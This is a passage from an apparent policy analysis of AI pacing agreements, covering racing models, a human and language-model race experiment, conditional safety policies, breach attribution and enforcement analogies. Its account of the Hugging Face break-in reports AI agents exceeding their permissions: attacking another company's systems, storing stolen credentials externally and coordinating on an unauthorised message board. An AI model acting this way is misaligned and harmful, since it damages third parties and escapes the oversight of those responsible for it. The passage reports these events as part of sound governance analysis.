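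In this model, firms' speeds are complements. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita is dean. By the same logic, rivals would speed up after a breach. A firm can therefore have a selfish reason to restrain itself, or to ask for regulation that restrains everyone, as long as the others believe the restraint will last.

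The model also has a critical market size, which is the number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm instead of a positive one. Firms race even above this size. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

A simple example shows why a firm might join a race it would not start. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whether one firm races or two. A firm racing alone has an expected result of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60, so it does better to stay out and get zero. If a rival is already racing, staying out is worth −120, because the firm still bears the risk but cannot win. Joining gives it an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which raises its expected result to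 −90.

The gain from joining therefore jumps from −60 to +30 when the first rival starts racing. It then falls to 20 with two rivals in the race and 6 with nine, because each firm is less likely to win. The first breach encourages a second, but later ones make joining less attractive. An expected penalty of 10 would keep a firm out of a race with more than five rivals in it, but would not stop it from joining a single rival.

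Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical market size. In a market with few firms, the extra resources can improve safety. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if it left a small number of firms with less to spend on safety.

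*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, reaches a different conclusion about the effect of adding competitors. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it exceeds some unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and adding players makes them less reckless. Competitors match one another in both models, but the models differ on whether a crowded industry is more dangerous. Evidence that competition makes AI riskier is therefore not enough to show that one developer's breach leads to another's.

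### Reasons to hold back when a rival goes ahead

A developer might respond to a rival's breach by becoming more careful, because the breach has increased the danger and a second one would increase it further. Shared risk encourages this caution only if holding back reduces the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so the leader can lower it by slowing down, but a firm that is behind cannot. The firm behind can pause and rely on the leader's interest in its own survival. If the hazard is constant and the firms are patient enough, they can do better than pacing by taking turns, with one developing while the other holds back.

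*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shared danger does not restrain the race, because the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. A developer that expects its rival to deploy the same dangerous system next month does not avoid the catastrophe by waiting. This describes a follower's position in Fudenberg and Koh's model well, but not the position of a leader that could delay the danger for years by stopping. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how far ahead the leading developer is and whether it thinks its rivals would develop the same system anyway.

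In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, whether a rival's restraint leads others to slow down depends on the size of the prize. Each of N labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. If no catastrophe happens, every lab keeps a stake B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, with better odds the earlier it arrives. When one lab slows down a little, the others slow down too if

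Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is lower. Two effects work against each other. The remaining labs are now more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But unless a lab was already the favourite, extra speed now improves its odds by more. With two labs, caution always prevails. With three, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times the stake, with five more than 15 times, and with ten more than 80 times. Speeds are therefore more likely to be substitutes in a large industry, unless the winner takes nearly everything.

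Gan's main example has three labs and a prize of exactly 3 times the stake, so the other labs don't respond if one lab shows a little restraint, but they do if it shows a lot. If one lab cuts its research from 50 to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule imposing the same cut on all three would reduce it to 6 per cent. The starting figure of 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to it, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

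If all three labs promised to keep to the lower level, the promise would not hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough for the three labs acting together. Nearly all of this difference comes from the contest for the prize, and very little from the fact that each lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds. Making development safer without limiting its speed can also lead labs to go faster. In Gan's example, if every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent.

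A developer may also wait because it can learn from a rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately and decide later. A release shows whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw a product that proves unsafe. The firms' technologies tend to share flaws, so each can learn from the other's release. But the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market.

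Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that two firms' products share a serious flaw, and private testing cannot show whether they do. Releasing now brings an expected loss of 2 this year. If the technology proves safe, next year's profit is 10 for a firm that released alone, 6 for one that followed later and 8 each if both released at the start. If neither releases, neither learns enough to enter the market, so a firm whose rival is waiting gains by releasing, with an expected profit of 5 (−2 + 0.7 × 10). If the rival has already released, releasing too is worth 3.6 (−2 + 0.7 × 8), while waiting to see what happens is worth 4.2 (0.7 × 6), so one firm's risk-taking discourages the other's.

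This depends on how much a follower loses. If a follower could earn only 3 next year, waiting would be worth 2.1, and the second firm would release at once. Choi and colleagues also find that when private testing is more informative than watching a rival's release, one firm's early release makes the other more inclined to release early. Both firms may then rush because each expects the other to, which the researchers attribute to a "fear of missing out". As a flaw becomes more likely, the usual result changes, first from a rush to too little experimentation, and then to both firms waiting.

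Waiting to see the result of a rival's experiment makes most sense for products that fail visibly and that a company can withdraw, and much less sense for the dangers that pacing agreements are meant to address. If a rival skips a 60-day wait and nothing goes wrong, that is little evidence that the next skipped wait would be safe, and if the result is a catastrophe, nobody can use the lesson.

### What players do in an experimental race

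In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival technology companies. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

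Choosing Unsafe also increased the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent version and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants were not. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

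A rival's last move was a much better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. The payments within each round don't explain this, since Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the rival chose. Players may have been trying to stay in contention for the prize, or just reciprocating.

The players may also have copied each other less than it seems. Two bold players will both choose Unsafe often, even if neither pays attention to the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the estimated effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large as in a comparable analysis without this adjustment, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. They call these results exploratory and warn against reading them as causal.

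The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In a more detailed analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was statistically significant only after adjusting for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were more likely to choose it again.

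The experiment gives some support to the idea that risk-taking spreads between competitors, but its setting differs from a pacing agreement. The setback hurt only the winner, so no shared danger gave players a reason to hold back. Players had made no promise and faced no enforcer, and they could see each other's choices after every round. Company managers also answer to boards, investors and lawyers, and have far more than £2 at stake. In a closer test, players would agree to choose Safe, some of their moves would be hidden, and a disaster would hurt both players.

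*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants, who chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time.

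The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when in last place. But when the researchers described the executive it was playing as a bold risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when in last place (50 per cent).

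These results provide little evidence of how AI companies would behave, and it is not clear that all the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. In a simulation that used language models as competing developers, violations could therefore turn out to be complements or substitutes depending on the model and the wording of the instructions.

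### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written the racing argument into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that such a release had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

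The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

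Clauses like these make restraint conditional on what rivals do, and a developer that uses one does not break its promise. A whole industry could therefore relax its safeguards after a single breach. The stated reason is that one company's safeguards make less difference once a dangerous system is already available, not that the company would lose business. This works in the same direction as a rising g(k), because it weakens the reason not to follow a rival.

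OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, which limits how far they can fall. If every developer had this condition, one careless release could lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to the same level, but no lower. The requirement to confirm what happened offers some protection against false alarms. It is easy to tell who released a model, since companies put their names on them. It is harder to judge from outside whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to conclude that they are not.

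A conditional clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if its rivals do, can also work as a threat, much like the promise in Fudenberg and Koh's model to race if the other firm does. A developer that knows its rivals will follow has less to gain from relaxing its safeguards first. But the threat deters only developers that would rather everyone kept their safeguards than everyone relaxed them.

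## Can a breach be traced to the AI developer that committed it?

Of the four views, the one about suspicion depends most on the evidence a breach leaves, because a rival's bad record reduces the blame a developer receives only if the rival could have left the same evidence.

Evidence from inside a company usually identifies the company. An auditor who finds an apparent breach in Anthropic's computing records knows whose records they are, and the only doubt is whether it really was a breach. Evidence from outside often shows that something happened but not who did it.

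| Evidence | What it can establish | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A company's audited computing records | How that company used its chips | Breaches smaller than the margin of error |
| An embedded assessor's findings | What happened at that company | Anything outside the assessor's remit |
| A report by a member of staff | Which company, and often which team | Whether the report is accurate |
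| A chip-location check | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing, and for whom |
| Chips missing from a national count | Somebody may have undeclared computing power | Who has it, and whether they broke a rule with it |
| A capable model of unknown origin | Somebody trained, copied or stole it | Who did |
| An attack by unidentified AI agents | Somebody's agents broke in | Whose they were, and whether anyone intended it |
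| A new model that resembles a rival's | Who released it | Whether its developer trained it on the rival's outputs |

### Computing records and inspections

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a system for producing evidence from inside each company. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours into a common unit, separate the jobs that advance AI capabilities from those that do not, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

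In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capabilities when it is not pacing itself and 20 per cent when it is. They think the basic version of the system would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure.

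If this means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 20 per cent could be using 26. The audit would easily catch a company that carried on at 66 per cent, but a company with a limit of 15 per cent could use 21 per cent without the audit proving a breach. The system is also still a proposal, and Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that they were not very confident in any given detail.

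The logs would help to check the 60-day wait as well as a limit on total capabilities research, because they would record, for each internal use of a model, which model it was, when it ran and which research jobs it launched. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research, including a delay before internal use, needs such records, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. But a new model might speed up research a good deal while using only a small share of a company's chips, so an error of 6 per cent could completely hide a breach of the wait.

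Dean and Larsen accept that executives could lie about the figures, or that staff could deceive the executives. They want companies to publish the figures where false statements are punished, first in the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and later in something with real liability, such as financial disclosures. A chief executive who was liable for the figures would have a strong reason to check whether they were true.

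Verification between countries is harder, since neither side wants to expose its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. That estimate already makes some unfavourable assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One scheme would combine verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that could run checks without revealing private information. Without cooperation, a country can learn only the broad outline of another's activity, such as how much it invests in computing and power.

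Checking where chips are is a narrower task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, which could begin immediately if countries allowed the visits. Alternatively, a chip could prove its approximate location by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Chips would probably need better tamper protection before anyone could rely on this second method.

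Even a perfect location check would not identify who was using a chip. In the example of the leaked log, all five developers rented capacity in the same data centre, so knowing where the chips were would not have narrowed the list of suspects. Investigators would still need the data centre's customer records or a witness.

Witnesses may be the best source of evidence in the near term. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of claim, whereas most other methods they reviewed needed years of research. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey that a self-described non-expert posted in December, found that technical tools were still not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

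### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*). Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the news site InternetUA that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

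An outside assessment can still leave a lot hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, it had the right to remove anything that was not already public.

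A regulator that trusted METR might accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise is in a harder position, because the evidence is kept secret to stop rivals from seeing it. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw all of it might not be sure.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks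 to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment, though they plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. In this small example, everyone knows which developer is responsible for the alleged breach, and people disagree only about whether it was one.

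These assessors mostly study how models behave, not whether a company waited 60 days before using one. METR comes closest to checking this in its work on research acceleration at Anthropic, which covers how the company uses its models to do research. A pacing law would probably have to give the assessors the added job of checking compliance, along with access to computing records.

Assessors also depend on companies for access. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. It acknowledged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers. This concern affected some of METR's drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stood by its conclusions. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that pressure.

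### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers often do it with their own models, but these companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

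Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence", using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

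The announcement gives no start dates for the campaigns, so readers can't work out how long the tracing took. But Anthropic did catch MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled it from OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave a congressional committee a more detailed account in February 2026, more than a year after the first signs.

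R1's developer was known from the start, and the only question was how it had made the model. A resemblance between two models is weak evidence of distillation, since both may have learned from similar text, including AI-generated text that other people had posted online. The account records in Anthropic's case are much stronger evidence because they link particular requests to particular companies.

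Anthropic's findings are persuasive but not conclusive. Several kinds of evidence were consistent with each other, and OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek of similar conduct. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it described its records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check how likely it is that someone else used the accounts.

If the findings are right, each of the three companies' breaches did little to hide the others. Each campaign left separate evidence, so evidence of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges did not weaken the case against Moonshot. Anthropic could tell the campaigns apart because all the requests went through its systems, which gave it records of them. When a company breaks a pacing rule on its own chips, its rivals have no such records.

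### The Hugging Face break-in

At first, even OpenAI did not know that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, or whether the agents ran on a commercial model or one that anyone could download.

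OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies traced the breach. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by its own agents, but nothing yet suggested that this activity was connected to the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account.

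When OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the break-in ended.

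OpenAI's responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face is about as certain as attribution gets, because the two companies' records matched on several details and OpenAI admitted responsibility. METR later spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR's remit did not cover how OpenAI had traced the attack to itself, so the account of those few days comes from the company. The two companies agreed on who was responsible before they agreed on what had happened. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that their first descriptions of the attack differed materially.

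OpenAI could have found out sooner. Its staff had investigated alerts about earlier agent activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the activity was. A company's records can therefore contain evidence of a breach for weeks before anyone there understands it. An auditor with the same records might not do much better unless it knew what to look for.

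Baliga and colleagues' model assumes that an attacker knows it is attacking and has weighed the risk of punishment. OpenAI had not chosen to attack, so there was no decision for the prospect of blame to deter, but that prospect might have made the company supervise its agents more closely. As developers hand more of their research to agents, some breaches of a pacing rule could happen in the same way, without anyone at the company choosing to cheat.

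The fast result also depended on OpenAI being willing to investigate and tell Hugging Face what it found. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. A developer that had deliberately broken a pacing law and faced a ruinous fine would have much less reason to come forward. Heavier penalties raise L, but they could also lower d by making confessions rarer, unless the law is more lenient with companies that report themselves.

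### A treaty breach in the atmosphere

A large breach of unknown origin has already occurred under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The treaty required every country to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that since 2012 the amount in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast as in the decade before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, and suspected unreported new production.

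Their measurements suggested that the gas came from eastern Asia but were not enough to identify the country. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In May 2019 Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, which used measurements from South Korea and Japan. They found that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and that most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

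This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The researchers could monitor only part of the world and found no significant increase elsewhere in that part, so the origin of the rest was uncertain. It had taken more than five years to discover the breach and another year to trace much of it to one region.

The atmospheric evidence identified a region but never a factory. That was enough because the treaty binds countries, and the region showed which country had a problem. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have the same advantage. If inspectors found chips missing from China's total, the United States could raise the matter with China without knowing which Chinese company had them. Regulators enforcing a domestic pacing law, however, would need to identify the company.

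Scientists could also measure CFC-11 from outside China, without anyone's permission, but AI training releases no gas that drifts across borders. The nearest substitute is a national chip count, which relies on records of production and sales. A gap might reflect smuggling or bad bookkeeping, and the count wouldn't show how anyone had used the missing chips. In February 2026, a senior American official said the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, as Just Security reports. Intelligence agencies can sometimes connect missing chips with a company, but they may not be willing to show other countries how they did it.

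### How many suspects there are

The number of plausible suspects depends on the kind of breach. Only a few companies have the computing power and other resources for frontier development, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). If someone breaks a 60-day wait that applies to frontier developers, the culprit must be one of these companies. Once a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public or stolen, far more people can copy, modify or run it.

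The table assumes that exactly one suspect is guilty and that all are equally likely to be guilty at first. The third column shows how strongly the evidence must favour one suspect over each of the others before that suspect is more likely guilty than not. The last column shows how suspicion of each of the others changes if everyone learns, before any such evidence appears, that one suspect cheats four times as often as each of the others.

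| Number of suspects | Initial suspicion of each | Evidence needed against one | Suspicion of each other suspect after one proves a frequent cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Any | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | More than 4 to 1 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 5% | More than 19 to 1 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 1% | More than 99 to 1 | 0.97% |

With five suspects, fairly modest evidence can identify the culprit, but one developer's bad record reduces suspicion of each of the others by more than a third. Identifying the culprit among 100 suspects takes far better evidence, and one bad record barely changes suspicion of the others. Blame dilution is therefore mainly a problem for small groups such as the frontier developers. If hundreds of people could have released a copied model, whoever did it would be hard to identify regardless of what the others have done.

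Investigators can also work by elimination when the group is small. Suppose three of the five developers have assessors who would each notice a breach at their company 80 per cent of the time. An anonymous log then proves that one of the five has cheated, but no assessor has found anything. The probability that each of the three assessed developers cheated falls from 20 to about 8 per cent. For each of the other two, it rises to about 38 per cent, which makes them the main suspects without any direct evidence against them.

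An innocent developer could avoid this by admitting assessors too. If all five developers did so and no assessor found anything, suspicion of each would return to 20 per cent, assuming the log was genuine. But the regulator would have more reason to think the log was a false alarm, because the assessors would have had only a one-in-five chance of missing a real breach. Nobody could do the same for copied models, since it would mean placing assessors with everyone who might have a copy.

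## How enforcers respond when several actors break a rule

An enforcer that knows exactly who broke a rule still has to decide how to respond. If several actors are guilty, it may run out of capacity, become more severe or give up. Breaches are complements if it runs out of capacity or gives up, and substitutes if it becomes more severe. There are examples of all three outside AI.

### Crime and policing in 238 metropolitan areas

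Crime-wave models assume that the chance of arrest falls as crime rises, so the same city can settle at a low or a high level of crime. Fu and Wolpin (2018), in *Structural Estimation of a Becker-Ehrlich Equilibrium Model of Crime*, fitted such a model to data on property crime in 238 US metropolitan areas in 2008. Local governments in the model choose how many police to employ, and residents then choose between working, staying at home and committing crimes. The chance that a criminal is arrested is

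exp(−γ(με)^ρ / s)

where μ is the crime rate, s is the number of police per resident, ε measures how inefficient the police are, and γ and ρ are positive. More police raise the chance of arrest, and more crime lowers it.

Fu and Wolpin could calculate every equilibrium of a simulated area because the same residents are the most inclined to crime in each one. They then chose the parameter values that best matched the model to 171 statistics on crime, arrests, police, jobs and earnings. With those values, about 80 per cent of the simulated areas had two equilibria, and fewer than 0.3 per cent had only one. The average spread of crime rates across a single area's equilibria was about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.7 points across the real areas.

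Some cities therefore seem to have more crime than others partly because they settled into a worse equilibrium. In the model, Atlanta has 6.1 crimes per 100 people, but would have 5.2 if it were in the same kind of equilibrium as Philadelphia, which has 5.1. Houston's rate would fall only from 6.5 to 6.4.

This is weaker evidence for multiple equilibria than the 80 per cent figure suggests. Fu and Wolpin assumed that more crime makes arrest less likely, so the data could determine only how strong the effect was. In the data, areas with more crime had lower arrest rates, but the correlation was only −0.20, about half as strong as the model predicted. The study shows that overloaded police could plausibly produce multiple equilibria in American cities, but it does not independently test whether they do.

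The estimated effect of extra police on crime depends on which equilibrium a group is assumed to be in. In Fu and Wolpin's model, increasing every police force by 20 per cent would cut crime by 8.2 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent for each extra 1 per cent of police. When they re-estimated the model, the reduction for each extra 1 per cent rose to 0.6 per cent if every area was assumed to be always in its worst equilibrium, and fell to 0.09 per cent if the best was assumed. The same 20 per cent increase would cut crime by more, 10.6 per cent, if a federal subsidy let each local government decide how many officers to hire.

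Sending extra police to the places with the most crime was often a poor choice. When Fu and Wolpin divided new officers between Philadelphia and Phoenix according to their crime rates, crime fell by 5.6 per cent. The best division based on full information about each area, including how efficient its police were, cut crime by 16 per cent. A regulator of AI developers would face a similar problem, since the company that breaks the rules most is not necessarily the one whose behaviour an extra inspector would change most.

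### What a backlog does to a regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, is a closer comparison for an AI regulator than a police force is. *Wearing out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2024) studied what the SEC's regional offices do when they already have many open cases, using companies that had corrected their published accounts, a step that often leads to an investigation.

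*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that when an SEC office's backlog was one standard deviation larger, the office was 10.4 per cent less likely to investigate a company that had issued a correction. If it did investigate, it was 19.4 per cent less likely to take enforcement action. Together, these effects would make a correction about 28 per cent less likely to end in enforcement. Busy offices also imposed smaller penalties and demanded fewer changes to how companies were run.

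This is good evidence that enforcers run out of capacity, although the effect is milder than in the example of ten developers and two cases. The evidence that companies respond by misbehaving more is weaker. Bonsall and colleagues found only modest signs that companies that escaped investigation during busy periods later manipulated their accounts more.

Busy SEC offices were just as likely as others to investigate misstated revenue, but they were less likely to take on the cases with the largest losses for shareholders, which took longer. They were also less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. A breach by a frontier AI developer would probably lead to a slow, complicated case against a company that lobbies heavily, so it might be among the first cases an overstretched regulator dropped.

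A larger backlog made SEC action less likely, which in turn made shareholders less likely to bring a class action. Private plaintiffs seem to follow the regulator more than they substitute for it.

A scandal can lead an enforcer to investigate one kind of violation more and others less. Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard (2013), in *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC*, studied the agency's response to option backdating, in which companies falsely dated share option grants to a day when the share price was lower. The SEC shifted investigations towards backdating and away from other accounting problems. As the scandal went on, its backdating investigations became less likely to target individuals and more likely to end without a fine. The SEC may have been overloaded, but the accounting errors in backdating cases were also getting smaller compared with those in other cases, so the later companies may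 have deserved lighter treatment.

### How punishing some people affects others

An enforcer with few staff can still deter many people if news of its cases spreads. Rincke and Traxler (2009), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, measured this effect in the enforcement of Austrian broadcasting fees. Every household with a television or radio had to register and pay, and about 94 per cent did so. Plain-clothes inspectors visited suspected evaders and earned €20 for each household they registered.

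Inspectors may prefer towns with many evaders, so simply comparing towns would be misleading. Rincke and Traxler therefore used the unusually snowy winter of 2005–06. Inspectors were not paid for travel time, so when it snowed heavily they avoided mountain towns and worked in places that were easier to reach. The snow changed how much enforcement each town received, and it had little to do with how honest the residents were.

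Across 1,275 municipalities over five months, each household that inspectors caught led about 0.36 others to register without a visit. At that rate, catching 20 of the 60 evaders in a town of 1,000 households would lead about seven of the other 40 to register. Most of the effect seemed to come from people talking to one another, since it was about as large when the researchers excluded households close to an inspected one.

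Hertie School's *Contagious compliance* describes a study by Francesco Drago, Friederike Mengel and Christian Traxler of a trial that randomly assigned letters to potential evaders. Using data on more than 500,000 rural households, they found that the letters also made nearby evaders who had not received one more likely to register. The effect on each neighbour was small, but the total effect on neighbours was close to the direct effect on recipients.

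In both studies, people responded to enforcement rather than to the violation itself. One actor's breach can therefore make others more cautious if they see the enforcer punish it, or bolder if they see the enforcer do nothing. The Austrian households had little idea how likely an inspection was, so they learned a lot from a neighbour's experience. AI developers employ lawyers who follow every case, so they would learn little from a tenth prosecution. They would learn much more from the first one under a new pacing law, because nobody would yet know whether the regulator was willing to act.

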